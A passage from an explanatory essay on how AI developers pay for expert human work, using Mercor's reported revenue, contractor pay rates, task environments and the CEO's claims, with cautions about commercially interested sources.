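Developers are spending heavily on expert work, although most of the available figures come from companies that sell it. Mercor recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers to train and evaluate models for customers including OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on a financial document, that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from foundation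 model developers.

Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million for those six months. At that share, a customer would pay about $150 for an hour that earns the contractor $100. Both figures are averages, and the share may differ for scarce specialists.

Advertised hourly rates vary widely by profession. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported that recruiters were offering lawyers $400. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* gives Mercor's top rates as $250 for dermatologists, $150 for poets and $45 for one video-editing job. These are advertised rates, and several are maximums, so they don't show what a typical contractor earns or how many hours of work are available.

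Paying contractors well doesn't guarantee that they will use their own judgement. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some doing so. If a contractor has a chatbot write the grading criteria, the developer would be paying for something it could produce itself for almost nothing.

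Spending is also moving beyond labels and written criteria to task environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises a job and a program or rubric checks the result. NVIDIA used expert-built tasks of this kind for Nemotron 3.5 Super. Foody (2026) reports in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. 茄子 notes that some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback on certain tasks, while Mercor maintains that experts remain irreplaceable in complex fields such as law.

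Foody is Mercor's chief executive, and his post announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He writes that demand for specialist knowledge grows as models become more capable, a claim that would appeal to Mercor's investors. He also refers to more than five million experts in its network "getting paid" to train models. Divided among that many people, the $410 million would be about $82 each for the half-year. Mint reports that Mercor hired just over 30,000 contractors in 2025, so the five million probably includes many people who have signed up but done little or no paid work.

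Gunjal and Mahmoud both worked with teams at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, so their research needs similar caution. Their findings don't obviously serve the company's interests, since one suggests that AI-written criteria can match physicians' and the other that criteria can make answers worse.

Mercor's revenue shows that developers value expert work, but the published figures don't separate spending on labels, criteria, tasks and tests of finished models. Developers also don't disclose how many criteria their experts write from scratch, how many they only review, or how much either kind improves a model. A developer could compare the options by spending the same amount on expert labels, expert-written criteria and AI-drafted criteria reviewed by experts, training a model on each, and having other experts compare the models' answers without seeing the criteria. No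 developer appears to have published such an experiment.
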